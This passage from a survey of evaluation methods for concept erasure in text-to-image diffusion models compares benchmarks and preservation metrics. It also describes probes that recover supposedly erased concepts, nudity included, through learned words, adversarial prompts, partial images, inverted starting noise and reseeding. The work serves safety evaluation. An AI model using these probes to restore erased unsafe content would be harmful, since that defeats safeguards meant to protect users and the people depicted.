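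SDEdit removed the likeness almost completely, with recognition rates of 0% to 2%, but it also changed Joe Biden's background, hair and tie, and gave Brad Pitt a hat. AntiMirror kept more of each picture and reduced recognition to 5% or less for five celebrities, though Angelina Jolie remained recognisable in 23% of images. AntiMirror hardly changed the images' CLIP similarity to the celebrity's name, because the clothes and setting still matched. Judging erasure by a low CLIP score can therefore make a careful replacement look like a failure.

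### Telling a replacement from a shortcut

A replacement must meet four requirements to count as legitimate rather than a shortcut. The table shows how they apply to the prompt "a red apple on the table", with a pear as the anchor.

| Requirement | Legitimate replacement | Shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| The rest of the scene survives | A pear on the table | A pear in an orchard |
| The replacement doesn't depict the target | Clearly a pear | A round red fruit with an apple's stalk |
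| The anchor is undamaged | "A pear on the table" gives the same sort of pear as before | Pears come out misshapen |
| The result holds for other wordings | "A Granny Smith by the lamp" gives no apple | The apple returns |

A pear on a different table meets the first requirement, as does the Replace output in Liu and colleagues' taxonomy. An evaluator can ask a vision-language model about the table as well as the apple, because the orchard image would pass if the only question were about the apple.

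The word "red" makes the second requirement harder to meet. Redirecting "apple" to "pear" leaves "red" in the prompt, and a round red pear can look much like an apple. Zhang and colleagues describe a similar effect after erasing blood, when words such as "red", "wound" and "stain" could still bring back bloodlike stains. An avocado might be a safer anchor than a pear, because people rarely picture one as red. The replacement must also be acceptable in its own right. SELECT replaces Spider-Man with Batman, which passes a Spider-Man detector but does not help a company worried about copyright.

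Damage to the anchor, the concept substituted for the erased one, is easy to overlook. Bui and colleagues include a term that protects it, and so do Chatthee and colleagues. SELECT protects other sibling concepts but omits the anchor from both its retained list and its tests of neighbours. When it turns cats into dogs, for example, it neither adds protection for dog prompts nor tests them. A test of an edit that replaces apples with pears should therefore include ordinary requests for pears and check that they haven't started to look like apples.

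Paraphrased prompts show how far the redirection extends beyond the concept's name. With SELECT, the targets still appeared in 0.5% of images when prompts used their usual names, but in 7.6% when prompts used synonyms or variants. For garbage trucks, the figures were 0% and 22%. Tests for apples should include prompts that name varieties such as Granny Smith, prompts in other languages, and prompts for scenes that imply apples without mentioning them, such as a cider orchard in autumn.

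## Tests of what should have stayed in the picture

An apple detector gives the same result for a pear on the table and a black frame, so an evaluator also has to check for everything else the prompt asked for. This is harder than looking for the target, because there is usually no correct picture to compare with. Most tests either use as references pictures that the original model generates for a similar prompt without the target, or ask a vision-language model what the image shows.

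### Comparison with a prompt that leaves the target out

Liu and colleagues built EvalIGMU, an evaluation framework that covers forgetting, preservation, image quality, resistance to adversarial prompts, and efficiency. Its main preservation measures compare images that the unlearned model generates from the target prompt t, such as "a red apple on the table", with images that the original model generates from a counterpart prompt p. The counterpart prompt omits the target or replaces it, as in "a table" or "a red cup on the table".

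The CLIP Score Difference Rate, or CSDR, measures how well each set matches p:

CSDR = 100 × average over all i and j of |CS(oᵢ, p) − CS(uⱼ, p)| ÷ CS(oᵢ, p)

Here oᵢ is the original model's i-th image for p, uⱼ is the unlearned model's j-th image for t, and CS is the CLIP score. Lower values mean better preservation. The formula compares both images with p, so the word "apple" is not used in the comparison.

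Suppose p is "a table" and each model draws two images. The original model's images score 0.30 and 0.25. The unlearned model draws a table without an apple, which scores 0.27, and a black frame, which scores 0.15. The differences are 10% and 50% relative to the first original image, and 8% and 40% relative to the second. The CSDR is the average of these four differences, 27%, and most of it comes from the black frame.

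If the unlearned model had generated exactly the same two images as the original, the CSDR would still be about 9%, because the formula also compares each image with the other one. Even total failure would score far below 100%, because CLIP assigns some similarity to almost any pairing of image and text. In *Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization*, the SAeUron method reached a 100% erasure rate while the mean CLIP score fell from 25.75 to 14.07, a drop that would give a CSDR of only about 45%.

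EvalIGMU combines CSDR with LPIPS (Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity), which measures the distance between two images in the features of a recognition network. It averages this distance over pairs from the same two sets. A black frame should be far from any picture of a table, but two good pictures of different tables can also be far apart, so LPIPS may give a correct edit a poor score because of ordinary variation between images.

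When the target concerns people, as nudity does, EvalIGMU also runs an object detector, YOLO v8, to check whether the image contains a person. The check is crude but easy to interpret. A black frame or an empty beach fails, and an image of a person passes whether the person is clothed or naked.

The framework measures image quality with FID, on prompts that depend on the target. For abstract targets such as nudity and artistic styles, FID compares the unlearned model's images for target prompts with the original model's images for the same prompts with the target removed, so blank outputs would raise it. For concrete targets such as churches, both models receive prompts in which something else replaces the target. The test therefore includes no prompts about churches, and the unlearned model could return a black frame for all such prompts without affecting its FID. Only CSDR and LPIPS would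 reflect the missing content.

### What ten methods preserved

Liu and colleagues tested ten methods on four targets: nudity, Van Gogh's style, churches and parachutes. Most methods removed nudity and parachutes well but did poorly on churches. The researchers scored preservation by combining CSDR and LPIPS, and almost all the scores were poor. Only SPM and FMN scored moderately well, and only for churches and parachutes.

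SPM and FMN were also the two methods that failed to remove churches. If an edit hardly changes a model, the model will still draw the river beside the church, so their preservation scores may reflect weak editing more than careful editing.

FMN also did best when YOLO was used to detect people after nudity erasure. Receler produced no detectable person in up to 38.58% of images. YOLO may have missed some people, but a loss this large is serious if the user asked for someone playing on a beach. In the study by Komaei Koma and colleagues, however, Receler lost only 4% on prompts that had been rewritten without nudity. The two results are compatible if Receler draws people normally for harmless prompts and loses them when the prompt mentions nudity.

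The FID results were better for churches and parachutes than for nudity and Van Gogh's style, and Liu and colleagues conclude that current methods struggle with abstract targets. The conclusion is shaky because the two groups were tested differently. For churches and parachutes, FID used prompts with the target already removed, which are surely easier for an edited model.

### The rest of the same prompt

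Before EvalIGMU, *Six-CD* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2024) tested what remains of a target prompt, which it calls in-prompt retainability. In one failure, the prompt described Iron Man watching fireworks by a lake at night. After a method called SDD had erased Iron Man, the fireworks disappeared too.

Six-CD covers harmful content, nudity, celebrities, copyrighted characters, objects and art styles. Each prompt in its in-prompt test has two versions, one with the target and one without it, such as "Mickey Mouse is eating a burger" and "eating a burger". The edited model generates an image from the first, and CLIP measures how well that image matches the second. Noise, a harbour or a black frame should score low, because none of them shows anyone eating a burger.

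To check the measure, Ren and colleagues showed 15 people 50 pairs of images and asked which image in each pair better matched the remaining prompt. CLIP's rankings were the same as people's in 86.86% of the 750 judgements. When the two CLIP scores differed by more than 0.03, agreement rose to 95.24%. The in-prompt score is therefore good at ranking two outputs that clearly differ, but less reliable when they are similar.

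The in-prompt score was lower than the score on ordinary harmless prompts across ten methods and all six categories. The ordinary prompts described different scenes, so Ren and colleagues repeated the comparison with harmless versions of the prompts used for the in-prompt score. The gap remained in almost every case.

Not all of the gap is damage, however. On a generator called DPO-Diffusion, the method EMCID left nudity in 89% of images, so it removed little of the target. Its in-prompt score for nudity was still 0.293, compared with 0.332 on harmless prompts. Part of that difference probably comes from the nudity itself, which the harmless version of the prompt doesn't mention. The fair baseline is the unedited model's score on the same target prompts, and a perfect edit might well score higher.

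MACE had the largest losses on both kinds of prompt. It uses a segmentation tool to find the part of the image that contains the target, and optimises that part. Ren and colleagues suspect that it therefore neglects the rest of the image. MACE scored well when they used it without segmentation to erase art styles. This supports their explanation but doesn't settle it, since styles differ from objects in other ways too.

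A similarity score can't show which part of a scene is missing. *Holistic Unlearning Benchmark* (Moon, Lee and colleagues, 2024) uses questions instead. It covers 33 concepts: ten celebrities, ten artistic styles, ten characters or other intellectual property, and three kinds of unsafe content. Each concept has 16,000 prompts, of which 10,000 are ordinary English prompts, 5,000 are translations and 1,000 are adversarial.

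In the test called selective alignment, a language model lists the physical things in a prompt other than the target and writes a question about each. A vision-language model then answers the questions from the image, and the score is the share of yes answers. For the apple prompt, the question would be whether there is a table. A black frame, a harbour and a pear in an orchard would all score zero. A printed refusal should also fail, though it might get a good CLIP score if it repeated the word "table".

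Moon and colleagues tested seven methods on Stable Diffusion 1.5. The table gives their overall averages. The last column shows pinpoint-ness, their measure of over-erasure, which is the share of images in which the model successfully drew a concept close to the target.

| Model | Images still showing the target | Other things in the prompt | Nearby concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 64.9% | 56.4% | 59.2% |
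| Receler | 8.6% | 49.7% | 31.6% |
| ESD | 14.3% | 54.8% | 26.0% |
| MACE | 14.8% | 56.6% | 30.6% |
| Selective Amnesia | 17.3% | 50.8% | 13.1% |
| Safe Latent Diffusion | 22.8% | 56.9% | 50.2% |
| Unified Concept Editing | 25.0% | 57.7% | 53.5% |
| Ablating Concepts | 30.1% | 60.1% | 52.8% |

Receler was the best at removing the target but the worst at keeping the rest of the prompt. The losses in the middle column are modest, so none of these models can have been returning blank images on a large scale. Four of the edited models did better than the original. Moon and colleagues suggest that this is because the original model also has to draw the target, which leaves less room for the other things in the picture.

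They left unsafe content out of this test because it tends to affect the whole prompt. That is understandable, but the test therefore doesn't cover the kind of target for which Liu and colleagues found that people disappeared from the images.

*Erasing with Precision* (Fuchi and Takagi, 2025) also includes the target prompt in its evaluation, EraseEval, which measures how well the image reflects a prompt containing the target, how the erasure affects related concepts, and whether other concepts are preserved. A black frame should fail the first criterion. Fuchi and Takagi consider all three criteria fundamental, but some of the methods they tested did not score well.

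### Neighbouring concepts

Other benchmarks measure damage on prompts that don't name the target. Zhang and colleagues use two such measures in *UNLEARNCANVAS*, both based on a classifier's accuracy on the edited model's images. If the erased target is Van Gogh's style, in-domain retain accuracy covers all the dataset's other styles, and cross-domain retain accuracy covers its objects. None of the nine methods they compared was best on every measure.

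A model that generated only brick walls would do badly on both, but one that returned a black frame only when the prompt said "Van Gogh" would pass both and also achieve perfect unlearning accuracy. An average over dozens of styles can also hide serious damage to the few that resemble the target.

*EMMA* (Wei, Nakashima and Garcia, 2025) therefore tests similar concepts separately from random ones. It covers 206 concepts: 79 everyday objects, 50 celebrities, 40 art styles, 30 logos and seven kinds of unsafe content. For most targets, ChatGPT picked the five most similar concepts in the same category. The table shows how often each model drew the requested object after another object had been erased.

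| Model | Random objects | Similar objects |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 94.4% | 94.5% |
| Unified Concept Editing | 93.4% | 86.0% |
| MACE | 91.6% | 79.4% |
| ESD | 87.8% | 74.6% |

Testing only random objects would have understated MACE's loss, which was three percentage points on those objects but fifteen on objects similar to the erased one. Models edited to erase bicycles, for instance, had difficulty with motorbikes.

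If the detector misses a motorbike, the error counts against the model in these figures, whereas missing an erased object raises unlearning accuracy. These detector errors could be substantial. The supplement to *EMMA* reports that the object detector's labels overlapped with human labels by 0.970 on the original model's images and by 0.678 on edited models' images, although the edited models also received harder, descriptive prompts.

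EMMA's FID results show why image quality isn't a reliable measure of preservation. In the object tests, ESD had the lowest retention in the table, but its FID was 34.81, better than the original model's 42.85. Wei and colleagues compute FID between ordinary COCO photographs and images from all the prompts, including those that name the target. A model that responds to "an image of a dog" with assorted unrelated scenes might therefore improve its FID, because those scenes could resemble COCO more closely than pictures of dogs would. Black frames would presumably make the score worse.

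EMMA also checks for a less visible change in how people look when the prompt doesn't describe their appearance. Wei and colleagues measured whether images of "a person" were closer to images of men or of women. The original model leaned slightly towards men, and ESD increased this lean for all five kinds of target. The differences in the score were very small, but none of the other tests here would detect such a shift.

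*Erasing More Than Intended?* (Amara, Humayun and colleagues, 2025) introduces EraseBench, a benchmark of more than 100 concepts. It covers four kinds of relation between concepts: objects that look alike, artists with similar styles, members of one broader category such as goldfish and guppies, and pairs that often occur together such as the sun and moon. The paper tests five methods, using CLIP as a classifier.

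The damage depended heavily on how a concept was related to the erased target. Receler's accuracy on objects that looked like the target was 65.4%, compared with 85.0% for the original model. Its accuracy was 22.8% compared with 69.0% for artists with similar styles, and 36.7% compared with 92.1% within a broader category. Receler and MACE often drew pictures unrelated to the prompt. Unified Concept Editing stayed close to the original model on similar objects, at 82.7%, but left far more of the targets in place.

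Amara and colleagues used an empty prompt as the anchor for methods that need one. Using a concept closely related to the target instead might have reduced some of these losses, given the results of Bui and colleagues.

Besides checking whether images showed the right thing, Amara and colleagues scored their visual quality with a model trained on human feedback about flaws. Higher scores mean fewer flaws. After Unified Concept Editing was used to erase cats, the score for related animals fell from 87.71 to 72.44. Typical flaws were misplaced body parts, cropped subjects and a lack of sharpness. Eleven people who compared 50 pairs of images also preferred the original model's quality, but their preference was much weaker on how well the images matched the text.

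EraseBench also includes a question-answering test, Gecko. One prompt describes a tiger on a rocky outcrop with mountains and a blue sky. After MACE erased cats, the image still matched parts of the prompt but had no tiger. For MACE, the average Gecko score on prompts that named an erased concept fell from 84.1 to 38.2. That figure can't be interpreted by itself, because some of the questions are about the erased concept, which should be missing. To distinguish a clean edit from a blank image, the benchmark would need to score the remaining questions separately, as Moon and colleagues do.

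Some neighbours are hard to predict. When Moon and colleagues erased Pikachu, the yellow Pokémon character, models became worse at drawing bananas. The original model drew a banana in eight of ten images, compared with one for Receler and two each for ESD and Selective Amnesia. In an example from MACE, the banana was the wrong colour. Bananas came up because Moon and colleagues had searched a dictionary for the 100 words closest to each target in CLIP's embedding space. A person listing concepts similar to Pikachu would probably have listed only other cartoon characters.

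Yeats, Hannan and colleagues (2025), in *Automating Evaluation of Diffusion Model Unlearning with (Vision-) Language Model World Knowledge*, let a language model choose the neighbours. Their tool, autoeval-dmun, works in four steps:

1. The language model lists ten concepts near the target. It does this three times, and the tool merges the lists.
2. The language model ranks shuffled versions of the merged list by relevance to the target, and the tool keeps the ten concepts with the best average rank.
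3. The original and the edited model each draw 30 images of every concept.
4. The tool measures the distance between the two sets with KID, a relative of FID.

For "Formula 1 car", the concepts that the language model ranked as closest tended to be damaged most, and more capable language models predicted the damage better. Donald Duck, Goofy and Winnie the Pooh were among the concepts worst affected when ESD was used to unlearn Mickey Mouse. The tool is useful for targets that no fixed benchmark covers, though ten concepts are few and a language model might also miss the banana.

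KID is not useful for judging the target prompt itself. A correct edit and a black frame both change the distribution of images, so a large distance could mean either success or failure.

### Which trivial outputs each test would catch

The hardest case for most benchmarks to detect is a model that behaves normally unless a prompt names the target, in which case it returns a blank or unrelated picture. The table shows which tests should detect it.

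| Test | What has to survive | Would it catch a blank or unrelated picture given only for target prompts? |
|---|---|---|
| EvalIGMU | The rest of the target prompt | Yes, through CSDR and LPIPS |
| Six-CD | The rest of the target prompt, and harmless prompts | Yes |
| Holistic Unlearning Benchmark | Other things in the target prompt, nearby concepts and ordinary captions | Yes, except for unsafe content |
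| EraseEval | The content of the target prompt, and other concepts | Probably |
| EraseBench | Related concepts | Only if the questions about the target are scored separately |
| EMMA | Random and similar concepts | A blank perhaps, through FID; an unrelated picture probably not |
| UNLEARNCANVAS | Other styles and objects | No |
| autoeval-dmun | Nearby concepts | No |

All eight should detect a model that has collapsed on every prompt. *Stress Testing Concept Erasure with Large Language Model Agents* (2026) notes that evaluations increasingly report results on neighbouring concepts, compositional prompts, paraphrases, and changes of style or context. Neighbours and paraphrases are worth testing, but a model can pass on both and still omit the whole scene when a prompt includes an apple.

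### FADE and the reference model

FADE (Functional Alignment for Distributional Equivalence) replaces separate checks with one comparison between the unlearned model and a reference model that never learned from the unwanted data. It therefore applies the older, retrained-model standard. In outline, both models generate samples, and the evaluator estimates the probability each model assigns to the other's samples. If the two models behave alike, each should assign about the same probability to the other's samples as to its own.

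The unlearned model and the reference model have to be compared in both directions. The reference model would almost never produce a black frame for "a red apple on the table", so it would give the unlearned model's blanks a very low probability. But if the unlearned model always returned the same good picture of a table with a cup, the reference model might give that picture a fairly high probability. Only the reverse comparison would reveal the failure, because the unlearned model would give a low probability to all the other tables that the reference model generates.

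FADE can therefore detect blanks, refusals and arbitrary replacements without a detector for any of them. It may also be stricter than users want. For example, it could penalise a sensible substitution if the reference model would rarely generate the substitute.

FADE also has the weakness that Bogen and colleagues found in the retrained-model standard, so a good match doesn't guarantee that the target is absent.

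Researchers can train a reference model for a small dataset, but doing so for each concept erased from a large generator would defeat the purpose of unlearning. For diffusion models, the comparison also has to use approximate probabilities, as Selective Amnesia does in training.

### Six outputs for one prompt

The table below gives illustrative scores, from 0 to 1, for six possible outputs for the prompt "a red apple on the table". "Target absent" is whether a perfect apple detector finds no apple, "remaining prompt" is whether the picture shows a table, and "image quality" is a rating of the picture without regard to the prompt.

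| Output | Target absent | Remaining prompt | Image quality | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct edit: the table without the apple | 1 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.97 |
| Black frame | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.33 |
| Refusal text | 1 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.43 |
| Pear in the same scene | 1 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.97 |
| Unrelated landscape | 1 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.63 |
| Apple still present | 0 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.63 |

No single column separates the good outputs from the bad ones. Every output except the apple passes the detector. The apple also passes the question about the table, as do the two good edits. The black frame and the refusal fail on image quality, but that measure doesn't distinguish the landscape from a correct edit.

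Real quality scores may separate models even less than this. Moon and colleagues rated images for target prompts with a model that predicts how attractive people will find them. The seven edited models averaged between 5.10 and 5.34, and the original model averaged 5.34. Selective Amnesia scored lowest, but only 0.24 below the original, even though it drew nearby concepts badly.

Even together, the three columns don't distinguish the correct edit from the pear. For most purposes this doesn't matter, because both are acceptable. An evaluator who wants to know which one the model tends to produce has to check what is on the table in the images.

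Averaging the three scores, as in the last column, gives the picture that still contains the apple 0.63, the same as the landscape and more than the refusal, even though the edit was meant to remove the apple. Taking the lowest of the three scores works better here because it gives both good edits 0.9 and the other four outputs 0.

Published rankings can also favor a method that changes little. Moon and colleagues ranked seven methods on nine measures and averaged the ranks. Unified Concept Editing came first, with an average rank of 2.8, although it was sixth of the seven at removing the target. When the target was unsafe content, 60.3% of its images still showed it, compared with 64.7% for the unedited model. The method came first or second on six of the nine measures, largely because it had changed the model so little.

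EraseEval avoids this by combining its criteria so that one low score pulls down the total. Amara and colleagues get a similar effect by taking the harmonic mean of scores for removal of the target, removal under synonyms, and accuracy on similar concepts. For objects that look alike, the unedited model scores 13.5, 9.8 and 85.0, which gives a harmonic mean of 16, compared with an ordinary average of 36.

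A stricter formula such as the harmonic mean still can't account for something that isn't measured. A model that returned a black frame for the target and all its synonyms, but otherwise drew exactly as the original does, would score 100, 100 and 85.0. Its harmonic mean would be about 94, compared with 77.6 for the best of the five real methods.

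## Tests of whether the concept is still in the model

A model that generates a pear on a table when prompted for "a red apple on the table" does what most users want, but it may still be able to draw perfect apples. A model that has kept this ability and one that has lost it can both produce either good pictures or blank ones.

| Output for "a red apple on the table" | The model can still draw apples | The model can no longer draw apples |
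|---|---|---|
| A table without an apple | The edit redirects the word "apple" and leaves most of the network alone | The aim of removal: apples are gone and tables survive |
| A blank, noise or a brick wall | A filter or a trained refusal blocks the request, and the generator behind it is intact | The edit has wrecked the generator, and apples went with everything else |

Harmless prompts usually distinguish the two cases in the bottom row, but those in the top row are much harder to tell apart because both models can produce good pictures for every ordinary prompt. To distinguish them, evaluators need probes, which are tests that look for remaining knowledge of the target without relying on ordinary prompts.

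### Avoiding a concept or destroying it

*When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* (Lu, Kriplani and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two ways an edit could stop a model from drawing churches. In guidance-based avoidance, the word "church" no longer steers the picture towards churches. In destruction-based removal, guidance still works, but the model has become unlikely to produce a church whatever the prompt.

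Bayes' rule makes the difference clearer:

p(picture | "church") ∝ p(picture) · p("church" | picture)

Here p(picture) is how likely the model is to produce a picture without any prompt, and p("church" | picture) is how well the word fits that picture. Avoidance changes how well the word fits but leaves pictures of churches as likely as before, so some other input may still produce them. Destruction lowers p(picture) for every church, which makes churches harder to produce from any input. Losses that train a model to treat the target's name like an anchor's are avoidance almost by design, though an actual edit can do some of both.

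### Seven methods under the same probes

Lu and colleagues used seven methods to erase 13 concepts from Stable Diffusion, one at a time. Ten were objects, such as churches, parachutes and garbage trucks, and three were the styles of Van Gogh, Picasso and Andy Warhol.

Task Vector trains a copy of the model to generate the target concept better, then subtracts the resulting weight changes from the original model. RECE repeatedly applies an edit like that of Unified Concept Editing (UCE), each time removing inputs that would bring the concept back. STEREO searches for prompts that bring the concept back and fine-tunes the model against them.

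The table gives the share of images in which a classifier recognised the erased object. For the learned word, Textual Inversion uses example pictures of the target to find an artificial word that makes the edited model draw it. The adversarial prompt comes from UnlearnDiffAtk, which searches for text with the same effect. For the partial image, the original model runs the first 10 of 50 denoising steps and the edited model runs the rest. The added-noise probe adds extra random noise to the picture at each step. The last column gives the share of images of other concepts that the classifier recognised, so higher is better there.

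| Method | Ordinary prompt | Learned word | Adversarial prompt | Partial image | Added noise | Unrelated concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.6% | 0.6% | 6.5% | 3.2% | 2.7% | 52.2% |
| STEREO | 0.0% | 6.3% | 3.7% | 21.2% | 1.1% | 52.8% |
| Task Vector | 2.2% | 6.2% | 10.3% | 6.1% | 11.0% | 60.4% |
| ESD-u | 1.0% | 31.8% | 16.6% | 36.9% | 27.7% | 70.4% |
| ESD-x | 3.6% | 65.9% | 21.0% | 54.8% | 30.7% | 71.3% |
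| RECE | 4.0% | 58.2% | 7.2% | 45.4% | 13.0% | 71.7% |
| UCE | 4.4% | 71.2% | 26.8% | 62.1% | 21.9% | 75.0% |

With ordinary prompts, all seven methods in one preprint look successful. Textual Inversion, the strongest of its probes, raised the share of images in which UCE recognisably drew the erased objects from 4.4% to 71.2%, close to the original model's 78.0% on the same objects. Gradient ascent stayed at 0.6%, but it recognisably drew unrelated concepts only 52.2% of the time, compared with 75.0% for UCE.

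With small exceptions, the methods that best preserved unrelated concepts were also the ones from which Textual Inversion most often recovered the target. This may be because destroying a concept also damages others that share its features, or because Textual Inversion fails on a damaged model that draws everything badly. General damage can't fully explain the result for gradient ascent, since that model still drew unrelated concepts about two-thirds as often as the original did, while the learned word almost never produced the target. It would help to run Textual Inversion on the same model for a concept it was meant to keep. If a model trained to forget churches allowed Textual Inversion to recover parachutes but not churches, the loss would be specific to churches.

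Differences of a few percentage points in the table probably mean little, because the classifier has labels only for the ten objects in the study and none for an unrecognisable picture.

The final version of the paper adds a probe in which a small classifier, trained on half-finished images, steers each denoising step towards the target. It revealed traces of the target in some models where the other probes had found none. But the classifier itself contains information about what the target looks like, so the probe's success can't be attributed entirely to the edited model.

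### Pictures that the original model began

The partial-image probe goes back at least to *Unlearning or Concealment?* by Sen Sharma, Sarkar and colleagues (2024). They had the original model do a chosen share of the denoising, then gave the result to the edited model. When the original did a quarter of the denoising, a model edited with ESD-x again produced Van Gogh's style, and one edited with Ablating Concepts again painted dragons in the style of the illustrator Greg Rutkowski. A model edited with SDD still didn't produce nudity. Sen Sharma and colleagues call the failures concealment because the edits had separated the concepts from their prompts without removing them.

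Lu and colleagues found that an even smaller start could be enough for an unlearned model to produce the target. When the original model ran the first five of 50 steps, the UCE model produced a recognisable target 42.7% of the time. RECE had resisted adversarial prompts fairly well, but it also completed many of these pictures. For STEREO, the rate was 3.2% after five steps and 21.2% after ten.

The early steps fix the broad shapes of a picture, so this probe gives the edited model part of the answer. If 49 of 50 steps were already done, almost any model could finish a picture of a church. The rise between five and ten steps may therefore reflect how much help the edited model received, as well as what it had retained. The low rates for gradient ascent show that a partial image isn't enough for every model, but the model edited with gradient ascent was also poor at drawing other things.

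Lu and colleagues also covered the centre of each picture with a white square and had the models fill it in. The classifier then recognised the target in 61.7% to 69.1% of the edited models' pictures, compared with 77.7% of the original model's. These rates are very weak evidence about the edits, because the square covered only about 19% of the picture and the classifier was given the whole image, so it could identify the church from a spire outside the square.

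The CLIP score of the filled-in area alone is more informative. It was 29.5 for the original model, 26.9 for UCE, 25.9 for Task Vector and 22.7 for STEREO. Task Vector had withstood Textual Inversion, yet it filled the gap in Van Gogh's *The Starry Night* recognisably. The rest of the picture can still affect this score, since the swirls around the gap are a strong hint about what belongs inside it.

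### Starting noise that rebuilds a picture

In *Memories of Forgotten Concepts*, Rusanovsky, Malnick and colleagues tested nine erasure methods on up to six concepts: nudity, Van Gogh's style, churches, garbage trucks, parachutes and tench (a fish). They took existing pictures of each concept and, for each picture, worked backwards to find starting noise from which the edited model would produce it. They argue that if a model has truly lost a concept, no likely starting noise should lead to a good picture of it.

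All nine methods failed this test. The edited models rebuilt the pictures well, typically with a peak signal-to-noise ratio of 25 decibels or more, which corresponds to an error of about 14 on the usual brightness scale of 0 to 255. To judge whether the noise was likely, Rusanovsky and colleagues compared it with noise recovered from ordinary photographs:

relative distance = D(noise for target pictures, random noise) ÷ D(noise for ordinary photographs, random noise)

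D compares the likelihood of the noise required for target pictures with that of the noise required for photographs of other things. A value near 1 means the noise for target pictures is no more unusual. The highest value was 2.49, for the model edited with ESD to remove parachutes, and many of the edited models scored about the same as the unedited one.

This test is stricter than the picture-editing experiment of Das and colleagues described earlier, where the noise at every step could correct the model's mistakes. Here only the starting noise can be chosen. It can still hold a lot of information, because it consists of 16,384 numbers, as many as Stable Diffusion 1.4 uses for a compressed picture.

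The likelihood check doesn't rule this out either. For noise z made up of d numbers, it is

−log p(z) = (d/2) · log 2π + ½ · Σ zᵢ²

A pattern's likelihood depends only on the sum of the squares of its values, so a pattern with a faint outline of a church in it counts as likely if its overall size is typical.

A user is also very unlikely to get the recovered noise by chance. In one model, from which EraseDiff had erased nudity, the formula gave an average of about 24,400 for the target pictures and 24,900 for ordinary photographs. Random noise averages about 23,300 with a standard deviation of 91, so both sets are more than ten standard deviations from what a user would normally get.

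Rusanovsky and colleagues tested whether working backwards from a picture to its starting noise is too powerful, in that it could make a model produce any image. They cut a picture of a church into small squares, shuffled them and tried to rebuild the shuffled picture with a model that had unlearned churches. The copy was poor, at 15 decibels, and its starting noise was less likely, so the choice of noise can't make a model produce anything at all. But when they put the rebuilt squares back in order, the CLIP similarity to "church" was only 10% lower than for the original picture, even though a classifier no longer recognised a church.

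That is one picture. A shuffled photograph doesn't resemble anything in the training data, but a church is made up of stone, windows and sky, which the model still has to draw in other images.

### The same prompt with new random noise

Freshly drawn random noise contains no information about the target, so if it produces a nude figure from an ordinary prompt, the figure has to come from the model. This makes new noise the most convincing probe when it succeeds. Users also draw new noise whenever they regenerate an image.

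Benchmarks often test each prompt with one fixed seed, the number that determines the starting noise. In *Weeding Out Bad Seeds*, Komaei Koma, Kasaei and colleagues (2026) took prompts that produced no nudity from an edited model with the benchmark's seed, and changed only the noise. Nudity returned in up to 55% of the images, depending on the erasure method. They call this probabilistic forgetting.

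They attribute this to the target appearing only for certain regions of starting noise, so most random training examples contain little to unlearn. Because training has to stop early to avoid damaging other concepts, some regions remain almost unchanged. When they gave more weight to noise that still produced nudity, the rate at which nudity returned fell by an average of 67.2% across four methods.

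The counts in *Unlearning at the Starting Line* show more exactly what a fixed seed can and can't reveal. The study used 200 prompts for explicit content and SD-Turbo, a version of Stable Diffusion that needs only one denoising step. AGE is the adaptive-anchor method of Bui and colleagues. Converted to percentages, the failures were:

| Model | One fixed seed per prompt | 20 seeds per prompt |
|---|---|---|
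| Original | 56.0% | 51.3% |
| EAP | 6.0% | 7.4% |
| AGE | 6.5% | 9.4% |
| ACE | 13.5% | 14.0% |
| ESD | 16.0% | 20.0% |
| Receler | 22.0% | 16.9% |

Testing with one seed gives a reasonably good estimate of the average failure rate here, though it overestimates the rate for Receler. But it can't establish that any particular prompt is safe. If a prompt produces nudity in one image out of ten, a single image will pass 90% of the time, while a set of 20 will contain at least one failure 88% of the time.

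Testing with one seed can also hide an improvement. When the researchers trained AGE on noise chosen to bring out the target, failures rose from 13 to 15 with the fixed seed but fell from 374 to 308 over 20 seeds.

Lu and colleagues' added-noise probe does not give the model a picture of the target. In one case it recovered a church after both Textual Inversion and the adversarial search had failed. However, the probe made 24 versions of each image and used CLIP to pick the one most like the target, so its rates are for the best of 24 attempts. A model that drew the target 4.4% of the time, as UCE did with ordinary prompts, would succeed at least once in 24 independent attempts about 66% of the time. The probe's attempts share a prompt and a seed, so they are far from independent, but repetition probably still accounts for part of the result.

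The preprint also sketches a proof that added noise gives an edited model a positive probability of drawing the target. The proof assumes that traces of the target remain, which is what a test needs to establish. Gaussian noise also gives every possible picture a positive probability. Even a model trained without any pictures of churches has some chance of drawing one, so only the size of the probability is useful to an evaluator.

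### What the replacement pictures suggest

Lu and colleagues also examined what replaced the target as they strengthened each edit. If an edit makes churches unlikely but leaves guidance working, the word "church" should still steer the model towards where churches used to be, and the model should produce something nearby that it can still draw. The replacements would then resemble one another. If the edit weakens guidance instead, the word has little effect, and the images should be as varied as those the model produces without a prompt.

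The results fit this account. Gradient ascent and Task Vector tended to produce one alternative, while both versions of ESD produced varied pictures. The researchers also measured the distance in CLIP's embedding space between these pictures and the original model's, using 25 images per concept. The distance grew roughly in proportion to the strength of the edit for gradient ascent and Task Vector, but levelled off for ESD.

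Consistent replacements are only indirect evidence that a concept has been removed, and Lu and colleagues caution that avoidance can produce them too. Edits with a chosen anchor are designed to produce them. A model that turns every cat into a dog, for example, is very consistent but may retain everything it needs to draw cats. A collapsed model that produces a brick wall for most prompts is also consistent. Consistency is therefore useful evidence mainly for methods without a specific anchor, in models that still draw other things properly.

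The division into avoidance and destruction isn't strict. Task Vector, STEREO and MACE resemble destruction under some probes and avoidance under others, and Lu and colleagues expect that future methods may need further categories. The 13 concepts they tested include no actions, relationships or abstract ideas such as violence. They also point out that the goal is sometimes unclear. For example, nobody has settled whether unlearning Van Gogh should also remove Edvard Munch.

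### Looking inside the network

An auditor can change the network's internal activity while it generates an image, instead of changing the input. *What Remains After Concept Erasure?* (Shi, Wei and colleagues, 2026) does this with sparse autoencoders, which are small networks that describe the activity inside a larger one as a combination of a few features from a long list.

The researchers trained the autoencoders on the original model only and used them to compare its activity with the edited model's. Using pairs of prompts that differed only in the target, such as a cat or a dog in the same scene, they found features that responded to the cat before the edit but responded less afterwards. They then added the original response back into the edited model as it generated new scenes, making the same change for every prompt. As a control, they made changes of equal size to randomly chosen features.

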